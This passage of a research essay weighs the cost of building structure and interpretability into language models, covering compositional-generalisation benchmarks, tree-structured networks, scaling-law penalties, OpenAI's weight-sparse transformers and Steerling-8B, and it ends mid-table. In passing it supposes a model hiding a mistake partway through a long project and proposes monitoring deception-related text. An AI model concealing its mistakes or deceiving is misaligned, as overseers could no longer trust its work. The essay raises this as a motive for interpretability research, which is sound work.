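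*Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (Yuen, Chan and Mishra, 2026) uses a language model to repair an AMR parser's mistakes. A companion program turns the parser's graph back into a sentence. GPT-4o compares this sentence with the original and edits the graph where the meaning has changed. In one case, the graph showed a teacher leaving instead of a student. The repairs raised a measure of similarity to human-made graphs from 0.671 to 0.706 on a set of difficult sentences, but only from 0.721 to 0.728 on more ordinary text. Given the results of Nguyen and colleagues, better graphs may not help language models much, but a solver needs a correct graph because it has no access to the original sentence.

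Sutton objects to hybrids in general. He says in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". The same article gives a counterexample from his own list of cases, the best chess program, Stockfish, which combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of possible moves. The article also describes a system by the computer scientist Jiayuan Mao in which a network recognises objects in a scene and a symbolic algorithm answers questions about how they relate. Mao says that a network alone would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, and that the hybrid needs a tenth as many.

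Sutton's objection is stronger against some hybrids than others. A chess tree, a database and a proof checker contain very little knowledge about the world, and they let a model use more computation. Hand-written rules for "next to" are closer to what Sutton warns against in "The Bitter Lesson", because someone has to keep adding to them.

### Small readable models as instruments

Structure could also stay outside the main model, in a separate network built for people to study. Leo Gao doubts that OpenAI's sparse models will ever match the best systems. But he thinks a readable model would still be extremely valuable for developing a theory of intelligence, even if it were 100 times behind the frontier in compute, or about one generation of GPT. He argues that people could learn a great deal from a readable GPT-3 even if aliens handed it over without explaining how to make another.

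On this argument, a readable model's lower capability matters much less, because nobody has to use the model for real work. A biologist who studies fruit flies doesn't need them to be as capable as people. But the mechanism the biologist cares about has to be the same in flies and people, and a readable model might be readable precisely because it solves a problem differently from the main model.

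There is a little evidence on each side. The circuit that OpenAI found for nested lists led to a correct prediction of a weakness in dense models too, so at least one lesson transferred. A developer who spent several months making a small DNA model easier to read expected single neurons to respond to two well-known DNA patterns, each 22 letters long, but found groups of neurons, each active at one position in a pattern. The most useful tool was a picture of how similar the model's internal vectors were to one another. A much more heavily trained model with a different architecture produced a visibly similar picture for the same protein.

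The final version of the DNA model also shows how a constraint can change what a model learns. DNA has two strands, and either one determines the other. The developer built this symmetry into the network, which made training much faster. Networks without the constraint had learned many features that stayed the same whichever strand the network read, but the constrained networks never seemed to learn them. Someone who studied only the constrained model would not have known those features existed.

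A small model may also lack the behaviour that matters most. GPT-3 could not have carried out a long project by itself, so a readable GPT-3 would contain no circuit for hiding a mistake halfway through one. Researchers could still use it to learn how a network stores facts or keeps track of a conversation, and then look for the same mechanisms in larger models.

Others hope that a readable GPT-4 would show how to build much more efficient systems, with one part for knowledge, another for planning and a slot for the goal. Gao is pessimistic about the efficiency and expects the same effort would bring far larger gains in ordinary capabilities research, because saving compute and understanding how a model generalises require different kinds of knowledge.

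## Did structure fail, or only hand-written structure?

The grammars that lost to neural networks had explicit structure, much of it written by hand. Either the structure or the fact that people wrote it could have held them back. If structure itself was the problem, networks built to be interpretable will have the same problem. If the problem was writing it by hand, a network that learns its own structure may avoid it. To investigate this, some researchers gave neural networks parse trees and measured whether the trees helped. Others tested whether networks without trees can handle new combinations of familiar words.

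### Networks shaped like parse trees

The 2013 sentiment network was one of many that combined word vectors by following a parse tree. Li, Luong and colleagues (2015), in *When Are Tree Structures Necessary for Deep Learning of Representations?*, use the phrase "the food is delicious" to explain how these differ from ordinary recurrent networks. A tree network combines "the" with "food" and "is" with "delicious", then combines the two results. A recurrent network works from left to right, adding one word at a time to a running summary. The arithmetic at each step is almost the same:

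tree: phrase = f(W × left part + V × right part)

sequence: new summary = f(W × old summary + V × next word)

W and V are tables of learned weights, and f is a fixed function. Nobody writes down what any word means. The tree determines only which parts of the sentence the network combines, so these networks are a fairly clean test of structure without hand-written meanings.

Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*, discarded even word order. Their network represents "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically, yet it did about as well as networks that model composition, and sometimes better, at judging sentiment and answering factual questions. It also trained in a fraction of the time. These results may reflect the tasks more than language, since the words in a film review usually reveal the verdict in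 any order.

Li and colleagues compared tree models with sequence models on five tasks, keeping the models and their training as similar as they could. The table gives accuracy for the stronger versions of both. These versions use LSTMs, recurrent networks that learn what to keep in memory, and the sequence version reads the sentence in both directions.

| Task | Tree | Sequence | Significantly better |
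|---|---|---|---|
| Rating film-review sentences on a five-point scale | 50.4% | 49.8% | Tree |
| Judging sentences positive or negative | 77.4% | 79.0% | Sequence |
| Matching quiz questions to answers | 55.8% | 56.4% | Neither |
| Naming the relation between two nouns | 76.7% | 75.2% | Tree |
| Naming the relation between two clauses | 56.4% | 57.5% | Sequence |

Tree models did best on the noun task. Given "My apartment has a pretty large kitchen", the model has to identify the kitchen as part of the apartment. A tree model combines the two nouns early, whereas a sequence model has to retain information about one until it reaches the other.

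The tree's small advantage on film reviews may have come mainly from breaking up long sentences. When Li and colleagues cut each sentence at its punctuation marks, processed the pieces separately and joined the results, the sequence model scored 50.7%. In "simple as the plot was, i still like it a lot", this reduces the distance between "simple" and the final prediction from 12 steps to 8.

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, tested this more directly by giving the network trees that had nothing to do with grammar. Take the sentence "Dogs in parks bark":

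- A parse tree joins "in" to "parks", then "dogs" to "in parks", then adds "bark".
- A balanced tree keeps cutting the sentence in half, so it joins "dogs" to "in" and "parks" to "bark".
- A right-branching tree starts at the end, joining "parks" to "bark", then adding "in", then "dogs".

They ran each version five times on ten tasks, which included sorting news by topic, textual entailment, and translation from English to Chinese. In the stronger setup, a recurrent network first read the sentence, so every word's vector already contained some context. The balanced trees scored higher than the parse trees on seven tasks, the same on one and lower on two. Most differences were tiny. The largest was on a task where the network had to reproduce its input. Parse trees scored 72.9 out of 100 for overlap with the original, balanced trees 76.0 and right-branching trees 80.4.

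Without the recurrent network, the parse trees scored higher than the balanced ones on seven of the ten tasks, but never by more than 0.4 points. So grammar may have helped a little when the model had no other source of context.

Shi and colleagues think the shape of the tree matters because it determines how many combinations separate each word from the final vector. In a balanced tree over 32 words, every word goes through five combinations. In a left-branching tree, the first word goes through 31. A right-branching tree keeps the first words closest to the final vector, which helps a network that has to produce its output starting with those words.

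Even the noun task now looks less favourable to grammar. Shi and colleagues' balanced trees scored 69.6% on the same sentences, and their parse trees scored 68.6%. The two experiments are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues' tree models used only the path through the parse tree between the two nouns, while Shi and colleagues' models used the whole sentence.

These results count against parse trees, but they don't show that structure is useless. Parse trees seem to have helped by providing short paths between words, which a transformer has without a tree because attention can connect any two words in one step. The tests also used ordinary datasets, where a model can do well by recognising patterns like those in its training data.

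Bowman, Manning and Potts (2015), in *Tree-structured composition in neural networks without tree-structured architectures*, compared sequence models with tree models on data from an artificial grammar, where the whole task was to interpret nested expressions. The sequence models could learn the nested structure from enough examples, so Bowman and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to doing without a tree. But the sequence models did worse than the tree models in every comparison, even with a lot of training data for such a simple grammar.

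### New combinations of familiar words

Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of words and structures seen in training. A grammar should be good at this, because a rule that works for one noun phrase works for all of them. Three benchmarks have become standard tests of this ability.

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, asks a model to turn commands into actions. For example, "look opposite left" becomes "turn left, turn left, look". In one version, the training commands include ones like "walk twice" but use "jump" only by itself, and the model then has to carry out "jump twice". People find this trivial, but standard neural networks failed at it, even though they did well on a random selection of commands.

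COGS, from 2020, uses sentences that look more like English, and the model has to turn each one into a formula. For "The dog chased the cat beside a car", the formula records that the dog did the chasing, the cat was chased and the cat was beside a car. In training, phrases like "beside a car" describe only the object of a sentence. A test sentence might be "The cat beside a car was chased", where the phrase describes the subject. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) reports that the original transformers got 96–99% of familiar kinds of sentence right but only 16–35% of the new combinations.

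Most of COGS tests new words in familiar structures. SLOG, from 2023, concentrates on new structures, with 1,000 test sentences in each of 17 categories. One category is centre embedding, which puts clauses inside one another, as in "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased saw ran." Here the dog chased the cat, the cat saw the mouse, and the mouse ran. The hardest version has between five and twelve levels. Such sentences are a good test of whether a system has learned a rule that it can apply repeatedly, although failing on them matters little for ordinary conversation, since hardly anyone could follow them by ear.

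The table shows some SLOG results from *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026). T5 and LLaMA are pretrained language models from Google and Meta. SLOG's creators trained them further to write the formulas. AM-Parser and Wei's parser are neurosymbolic. In both, a neural network gives each word a type and hand-written rules combine the types. Wei's parser uses a simplified form of CCG, the grammar formalism of the 2005 GeoQuery parser.

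| Percentage correct | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | CCG with BERT | CCG with DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre embedding, 5–12 levels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 80.6 | 99.3 |
| "The cat beside a car was chased" | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 92.8 | 94.5 |
| "The girl that Emma gave the cake to" | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 96.9 | 97.8 |
| "What did Emma like that Andrew dusted?" | 24.9 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 48.4 | 84.7 |
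| "What did a mouse award to a girl?" | 98.5 | 8.6 | 29.4 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| All 17 categories | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 75.9 | 90.7 |

Explicit rules clearly helped on deep centre embedding, where AM-Parser got nearly everything right and the two language models got nothing right. Wei's parser keeps the pretrained network that reads the sentence fixed and trains only about 30,000 weights on top of it, which takes eight minutes. Replacing BERT with DeBERTa, a stronger network of the same type, raised the parser's overall score by almost 15 points, so this structured system benefited from better pretraining. It did not benefit reliably, since with two other families of pretrained network, the large version did worse than the smaller one.

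The BERT version's 5-point lead over AM-Parser is not very reliable, since scores varied a good deal between training runs. The scoring rules also affect the results. On the last type of question in the table, T5 scored only 47.2% before the evaluators started ignoring differences in clause order and variable names.

### The ceiling in AM-Parser's rules

AM-Parser scored exactly 0% in two categories, on sentences like the third and fourth in the table. Wei traces this to the parser's rules, which can't express that "the girl" is the person who received the cake, or connect "what" with a verb in another clause. A better neural network can't fix that, because the rules can't build the right answer. The GeoQuery parser had the same coverage problem almost twenty years earlier.

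Wei's rules avoid the two zeros, but a person had to write them too. The system has 26 word types and 37 rules for combining them. Four of the types handle the relative clauses and questions that SLOG added to COGS, and two more resolve ambiguities. Someone who knew what the test contained therefore made sure the grammar covered it. That is reasonable for comparing two grammars, but it gives little evidence of how the parser would do on a construction nobody anticipated.

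AM-Parser's rules were designed for AMR, which ignores word order, so they don't distinguish left from right. CCG does this with the slashes in its categories. With BERT in both systems, Wei's CCG parser did better in all five categories where the position of a phrase changes, by an average of 29.9 points. AM-Parser did better in all six categories that test depth, by an average of 31.9. Wei accepts that the systems differ in other ways and that no experiment could remove direction from CCG without changing the rest. Still, the choice of structure seems to have mattered about as much as having structure at all.

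### Learning the rules

In a second paper, Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, kept the word types but let a network learn how to combine them. It works as follows:

1. BERT reads the sentence, and the system replaces each word's vector with one of 32 codes. This throws away most of what BERT has learned about the rest of the sentence.
2. A small network updates each position using only that position and its two neighbours. It uses the same weights everywhere, so anything it learns at one place applies at every other.
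3. The system repeats the update up to 60 times, which lets information spread and phrases merge.
4. A final layer reads off the type at each position.

This system scored 67.3% overall, slightly less than AM-Parser and far more than T5 or LLaMA. It got 100% on deep centre embedding, and 100% on sentences like "the girl that Emma gave the cake to", where AM-Parser scored zero. So learned rules can exceed the limits of hand-written ones. But the system got 0% on sentences like "The cat beside a car was chased", because in training, phrases like "the cat beside a car" came only after the verb.

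When Wei divided the test sentences by their CCG structure, the system got either all or none of each group right. Two constructions caused all 5,539 errors: a phrase describing the subject, and a question word standing for a verb's object. Nobody could have described T5's errors so briefly. For safety, a system that fails on whole categories that people can name in advance may be better than one that fails less often but unpredictably.

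However, Wei's system still relies on hand-written rules, now to prepare its training data. A program uses rules that Wei wrote to work out CCG derivations from the formulas, and the system trains on the steps of those derivations. T5 and LLaMA saw only the finished formulas, with the steps hidden, so some of the system's lead may come from this extra information and not from its structure.

Katrapati and Shrivastava (2025), in *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?*, came closer to removing people altogether. Their program searches the SCAN training commands for templates with gaps, such as "_ around _ twice", and an ordinary transformer trains on them. Accuracy reached 47.8% on new commands with "jump", but only about 20% when the model had to work out "around right" after seeing "around left". Some templates were wrong. "Walk around right" and "turn around right" look like the same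 pattern, but the first alternates turning with walking and the second consists only of turns. Katrapati and Shrivastava note that other methods get nearly perfect scores on SCAN by adding recombined training examples or drastically changing the network, but that nobody has shown that the network changes scale beyond such benchmarks.

People can also encourage structure during training without building it in. An and Du added a penalty to the loss of small transformers. If Φ(e) is the model's internal vector for an expression e, a compositional model should satisfy

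Φ(jump twice) ≈ T(Φ(jump))

where T is a learned operation for "twice" that works on "walk" and "look" too. The penalty grows with the difference between the two sides. It improved accuracy on new combinations, by an amount unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.023).

The penalty may not measure what it is supposed to. In the version An and Du trained, the operation receives the vectors for "jump" and "twice", and its target is their average. A network could learn to compute an average regardless of what the vectors contained. Accuracy did improve, but compositional structure may not be the reason.

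### What prompting and scale changed

Wei's 2026 comparison still uses T5 and LLaMA scores from 2023. Those scores are a poor guide to current models, which are far larger and usually write out intermediate steps before answering.

Intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on SCAN. *Towards Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models* (Mannekote, 2024) describes least-to-most prompting, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2022. The model breaks a command into simpler ones and solves them in order, using earlier answers to help with later ones. For "jump around left twice", it could first work out "jump around left" and then repeat the result. With 14 worked examples, this raised an OpenAI model's accuracy from 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to at least 99%. Some neurosymbolic systems had needed about 15,000 examples to do as well.

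The method did less well on COGS, where sentences are harder to break up. Drozdov and colleagues therefore changed it later in 2022 so that the model divided each sentence into a tree of phrases, which Mannekote compares to ordinary syntactic parsing. This brought back trees, but the model wrote them itself. That is some evidence against both the view that structure was simply a mistake and the view that it has to be part of the architecture.

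Increasing model size alone helped less at first. Mannekote cites a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues, who found that after training on the task, larger models handled new combinations no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. Larger models did improve when they learned from examples in the prompt, but they still did worse than much smaller models trained on the task. An and Du found that adding layers to their small transformers made almost no difference, though such small models are weak evidence about large ones.

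Not all newer results are better. *CompoST* (Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano, 2025) tested how well models of several sizes translate questions about DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, into formal queries. One question was who is both married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama. A model that can handle "the spouse of the child of Marian Shields Robinson" and "the spouse of Michelle Obama and parent of Malia Obama" has already processed every part of that question.

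The researchers varied how much of the full question the examples could cover. When examples contained up to three-quarters of the relations in the full pattern, F1 was 0.45. It fell to 0.26 when they contained up to half, and to 0.09 with up to a quarter. Even when the prompt included all the pieces a model needed, no score on the easiest set was above 0.57. A compositional program with the right lexicon should do much better, because the researchers generated the questions from a lexicon and a simple grammar.

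The Claude agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem had to write deeply nested expressions that Lean would accept, so they have evidently learned to combine parts in new ways. But they could correct their work whenever Lean rejected it, and nobody controlled what they had seen in pretraining, so their success isn't a substitute for a test like SLOG. Still, it is hard to believe after this that ordinary networks cannot, in principle, generalise compositionally. The older results fit better with the weaker claim that structure lets a system learn a rule from much less data.

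### Compositionality as a method

Potts (2019), in *Compositionality or generalization?*, treats compositionality more as a heuristic for finding good analyses than as a fact about language. One reason is that the principle by itself rules out very little. In 1994 the logician Wlodek Zadrozny showed that any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by adding an extra layer between expressions and their meanings. This works even when A and B have the same meaning but "C A" and "C B" don't, which would otherwise violate compositionality.

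To be useful, the principle has to be stricter. A common version allows a rule to use the meaning of each part only as a whole, not the meanings that went into it. Potts applies this to "Entering the restaurant, the chef greeted Sandy". The obvious rule is that whoever entered must be the subject of the main clause, the chef. The strict version excludes this rule, because applying it would mean picking the subject out of the finished meaning of "the chef greeted Sandy". A linguist who takes the principle seriously has to look for another explanation.

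The restriction helps here because the obvious rule, that a phrase's missing subject is the grammatical subject of the sentence, is wrong. Potts gives the example "Rich and creamy, your guests will never guess that this pie is light." The guests are the grammatical subject, but the pie is rich and creamy. Potts suggests that the missing subject is whatever the conversation is about, which in English is often, but not always, the grammatical subject.

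Potts nevertheless concludes that compositionality is "too constraining" when a system learns its meanings from data. He ends the talk by comparing traditional semantics, which gives deep insight but does not scale at all, with deep learning, which scales very well but is often opaque. Semantic parsing falls between them in both insight and scale. The first camp would expect this ordering, but it describes three existing approaches and doesn't prove that every future one must give up insight to scale.

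If any set of meanings can be made compositional by adding a layer, as Zadrozny's result suggests, then a compositional design does not guarantee that people will understand the network. A constraint that makes a network readable has to rule something out, and the parse trees show that even a principled constraint may rule out the wrong things.

### The missing comparison

Wei's two papers come close to the experiment that would settle the question. Both systems start from the same pretrained network and predict almost the same word types. The one with hand-written rules scored 75.9%, and the one that learned its rules scored 67.3%. The missing comparison is an ordinary transformer that starts from the same network and trains on the same derivation steps, but has no built-in restriction on how it combines words. Without it, we can't separate the effect of structure from the effect of training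 on the steps.

Researchers would then have to repeat the comparison with stronger pretrained networks and more data. They would test the systems on ordinary text to measure coverage, and on a newly invented language to make sure the answers weren't in the pretraining data. If the ordinary transformer pulled ahead of both structured systems as all three grew, structure itself would be the handicap, and models built to be interpretable would probably share it. If the system with learned rules overtook the hand-written one and kept up with the transformer, the hand-written grammars would have lost because people had to write them.

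## Does the cost of transparency grow with scale?

A structured model could perform worse than an ordinary one at every size and still be worth using, provided the gap stays the same. If the gap widens as both models grow, the structured model eventually becomes too weak for most purposes. Whether the gap is widening therefore matters even more than its current size.

### Fixed and growing penalties

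Over a limited range, a language model's loss falls with its training compute roughly according to

L = a · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the compute, and a and α are numbers that researchers fit to their results. This is simpler than the scaling law in the first section, because it uses total compute alone and leaves out the loss that no model can remove. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, measured α = 0.060 for ordinary models that predict the next token.

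Suppose a transparent model needs k times as much compute as an ordinary one to reach the same loss. With equal compute, it then performs like an ordinary model that had only C/k:

a · (C/k)^(−α) = k^α · a · C^(−α)

The transparent model's loss is therefore k^α times as high. We can also express k as a delay. If the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g every year, it is log k / log g years behind. The table uses α = 0.06 and two illustrative growth rates.

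| Extra compute needed (k) | Increase in loss at equal compute | Years behind if compute triples every year | Years behind if compute grows fivefold every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 32% | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 6.3 | 4.3 |

The delay would be longer if the transparent model had a smaller budget than its rivals, or if growth in compute slowed. If compute only doubled every year, a transparent model that needed 100 times as much compute as its rivals would be 6.6 years behind, even though it was no less efficient than before.

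A penalty is fixed if k stays the same at every scale. It grows if the transparent model has a smaller α, because its loss then falls more slowly. A difference of 0.01 between the fitted exponents is enough to turn a modest penalty into a serious one. If α is 0.06 for the ordinary model and 0.05 for the transparent one, every thousandfold increase in compute multiplies k by about 3.2, so a k of 2 would rise to about 6 after one such increase and about 20 after two.

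### Weight-sparse transformers

The most thorough attempt at a readable language model is also among the most expensive. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published language models that were trained on Python code and based on the design of GPT-2 (2019). After each training step, they kept only the weights furthest from zero in each table and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

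Gao and colleagues then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they used a pruning program to search for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The program froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, so it could no longer respond to the input. Their main measure of readability was the number of connections in the circuit.

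One task was to close a string of text with the right kind of quotation mark. In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
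2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.
3. If the value is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

The circuit has nine connections. According to OpenAI, it still works when the rest of the model is removed, and the model fails at the task without it. Its main components have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could plausibly have found the circuit by following those connections.

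Circuits get harder to understand very quickly as they grow. The circuit for nested lists, described in the first section, uses six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out further components with another 1,217 connections. They chose three circuits that looked simple, and each still took a researcher about a day.

### How readability changed with size

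Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with a similar loss. Bigger sparse models were both more capable and easier to read, even with the same number of nonzero weights, probably because those weights could be placed among more possible connections during training.

However, training on more text generally made the circuits larger, even though it lowered the loss. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit they still report in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They hope to build a readable model as capable as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights.

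The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. That is a delay of roughly three to six years, by the table above. Gao and colleagues did not fit k against scale, so their results show that the penalty is very large but not whether it grows.

Some of the penalty comes from training methods that people could improve. For example, many neurons never respond to anything, which wastes the compute spent on them. Later work combined a sparse core with a dense output layer. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* notes that this gives a better trade-off than making the whole model sparse.

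### What the extra compute buys

Small circuits are only a proxy for understanding, and later experiments give mixed evidence on how good a proxy they are. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* describes a replication with models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but only some sparse models did on the third.

The replication also included a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. No story follows that rule, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 components that got more than 95% of the answers right. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten components. This supports the earlier warning that pruning can produce misleading circuits, and makes the 16-fold difference harder to interpret.

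*Individual Parameters* avoids pruning by testing one weight at a time:

1. A program sets the weight to zero and records where in a body of text the model's predictions change most.
2. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. One weight, for example, mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".
3. The program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. A good rule restores at least 75% of the lost performance. Removing the weight only where the rule applies should also do at least 75% of the damage.
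4. The program repeats the test on ten new stretches of text. A rule that covers more than half of the text doesn't count, since it would say very little.

The conference abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* reports that 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights in the two sparse models passed the stricter test, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. On an easier test, which used one new stretch of text, the figures were 35% and 17% for the sparse models and 9% and 5% for the dense ones.

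Sparsity seems to make individual weights much easier to understand, but most of the remaining weights still have no reliable description. Even a good description covers only when a weight matters, so someone would still have to work out what the weight contributes.

Another way to limit the cost is to make only part of a model's behaviour readable. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal vectors into the other's. In one test, they changed the part of the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

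One proposal is to train a sparse model bridged to a dense one only on a narrow range of text that matters for safety, such as text involving deception. This would need far less compute than covering everything the dense model can do, but the dense model, which is the one people use, would remain opaque.

### The hardware lottery

Part of the 100-fold to 1,000-fold penalty comes from computer chips. The computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Sparse networks and the older networks shaped like parse trees were both poorly suited to the available hardware.

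Graphics processors, which train nearly all large models, are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. An Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second on the units built for this, but only about 60 trillion on its other units. In a weight-sparse network, most weights are zero and the rest are scattered irregularly among them. The processor can either multiply whole blocks that are almost entirely zeros, or pick out the nonzero weights and multiply them on the slower units.

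Skipping the zeros can make training at most about three times as fast. For each table of weights, a training step needs three large multiplications: one to make the prediction, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to work out how each weight should change. The first two can skip the zeros, but the third multiplies two dense tables, so it would take as long as before even if the first two took no time. Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to approximate the third multiplication, but they had not built a system that does so.

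Tree-shaped networks have a different problem because every sentence needs its own sequence of steps. For "Dogs in parks bark", a tree network starts by combining "in" and "parks", the second and third words. For "Old dogs bark loudly", it starts with "Old" and "dogs", the first and second. A recurrent network takes the same steps for both sentences, so a processor can handle thousands of sentences of the same length in one large multiplication. During training, a transformer can also process all the positions in a sentence at once.

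This qualifies Sutton's argument from the falling cost of computation. For neural networks, the computation that became cheap was mostly dense matrix multiplication, so the history partly shows which designs suited the available chips, and other chips might have favoured other designs.

But Gao and colleagues think luck explains only part of the gap. Any chip has to move scattered weights individually from memory to the circuits that use them, and the wiring for this takes up space that a dense design can use for arithmetic. They conclude that weight-sparse networks of this kind can never run as efficiently as dense ones.

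Some kinds of structure suit graphics processors. A mixture-of-experts model divides parts of the network into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each expert is dense inside, so it runs quickly. In their survey of models that are interpretable by design, Gao and colleagues (a different group from OpenAI's) treat this as a form of built-in interpretability, because people can see which experts processed a token. But each expert may be as hard to understand as any other dense network.

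### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs, which Adebayo heads, took a less demanding approach and left most of the network dense. Its language model Steerling-8B, which the company described in August 2026, has about 8 billion weights and a concept layer just before the output. The company's central claim is that interpretability imposes a small penalty that does not grow with scale.

To build a list of concepts, the company used a program that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from millions of documents and merged them into just over 33,000 concepts. A trained automatic labeller then marked which concepts appeared in each passage of more than a trillion tokens of text. Automatic labelling removes much of the annotation cost that held back semantic parsers, although the quality of the labels depends on the labeller.

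An ordinary transformer turns the text into a vector for each position, and the output layer uses this vector to score every possible token. Steerling first rewrites the vector h as a sum of three parts:

h = known + unknown + remainder

The known part is a weighted sum of vectors for the 33,000 named concepts. The unknown part is a similar sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns for itself. The remainder is what these two sums leave out. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of contributions from the three parts.

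In an invented example, the token "court" has a score of 5. Named concepts such as "criminal law" contribute 3, unnamed concepts contribute 1.5 and the remainder contributes 0.5. A person can see which named concepts raised the score and suppress "criminal law" to make the model less likely to write "court".

One of the company's measures, concept contribution, is the share of the score that comes from concepts, whether named or unnamed. Here it is 90%, and it would still be 90% if the named concepts contributed nothing and the unnamed ones contributed 4.5. Steerling's concept contribution is about 88%, but we can't tell from that how much of a typical prediction comes from named concepts.

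Madsen and colleagues could have raised the figure to 100% by removing the remainder, the last opaque channel in the design. They tried this on a smaller model, but performance fell so much that they kept the remainder.

### Testing the fixed offset

To measure the effect of scale, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of model, each with and without the concept layer. One kind predicts the next token. The other is a diffusion model, like Steerling, which can fill in hidden tokens within a block in any order. They trained several sizes of each kind at four levels of compute spanning about three orders of magnitude.

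The table shows their estimates of α and, with 90% intervals, of the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. Losses are comparable only between models of the same kind.

| | Without concept layer | With concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token models, α | 0.060 | 0.070 |
| Diffusion models, α | 0.053 | 0.072 |
| Next-token models, remaining loss | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
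| Diffusion models, remaining loss | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The two models in each pair have different values of α. If the concept layer multiplied the compute requirement by a fixed k, the values would be the same. Madsen and colleagues describe the difference between the exponents as a small, fixed offset, but a fixed difference in exponents makes the penalty change with scale. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the differences in the table would change the ratio of the two losses by 7% for next-token models and 12% for diffusion models. By comparison, the entire penalty for k = 2 is 4%.

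The change favours the interpretable models, but Madsen and colleagues don't conclude from it that these models are catching up with the ordinary ones and would eventually overtake them. They think the smallest models bias the slope. Every model had the same number of concepts, so the concept layer made up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights but only 4% of Steerling. The smallest interpretable models had little capacity left for anything else and did badly, which made the later improvement look steeper.

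This explanation is convincing, but it also weakens the company's claim. Without the bias, the interpretable models' α might equal the ordinary models', which would make the penalty fixed, or it might be slightly lower, which would make the penalty grow. We can't tell which from these experiments.

The estimates of the remaining loss are another reason for caution. Some loss remains because text is partly unpredictable, and the two models in each pair learned from the same text, so the estimates for both should be about the same. They differ by around 0.7, and the intervals are wide.

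The fits, based only on the small models, predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, forecasting 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72. But that difference of about 4% is as large as the penalty for k = 2, so a forecast with this much error could easily miss a doubling of k. More importantly, Madsen and colleagues report no 8-billion-weight version without the concept layer, so there is no direct measurement of k at that scale.

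They also project that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of a frontier model. This assumes that 33,000 concepts would still be enough. A model that encoded more knowledge would presumably need more concepts, and if their number grew in proportion to the network's width times its depth, the layer's share of the model would hardly fall.

### Does Steerling become easier to understand as it grows?

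Madsen and colleagues report that their models become more interpretable with scale on four measures that the company defined itself. One is concept contribution, and another uses a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the words a concept promotes match its name. All four improved with compute in the small models.

The full training run was less smooth. In its final third, the named and unnamed parts began to carry much more of the same information, so it became harder to separate their contributions. Madsen and colleagues blame two features of the training schedule and say the effect was not visible in their small tests. A further stage of training reduced the overlap by 19%. (A later section covers concept leakage, in which a concept's value comes to carry information unrelated to its name.)

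Even perfect scores on these measures would leave most of the model unexplained. About 96% of Steerling's weights are outside the concept layer, nearly all of them in an ordinary transformer that computes how active each concept is. A reader might learn that the concept "criminal law" made the model write "court", but not why that concept was active, which may matter more for a safety case.

The two approaches probably differ in cost largely because Steerling makes only the last step of the computation readable, whereas OpenAI's sparse models are meant to be readable all the way through. Even if the concept layer turns out to have a small, fixed cost, we won't know the cost of making the rest of the transformer readable.

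### Benchmark results

Madsen and colleagues also compared Steerling with six open models of similar size, which used two to 16 times as much training compute. The average covers seven benchmarks, including MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

| Model | Average | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 46.4 | 8.0 |
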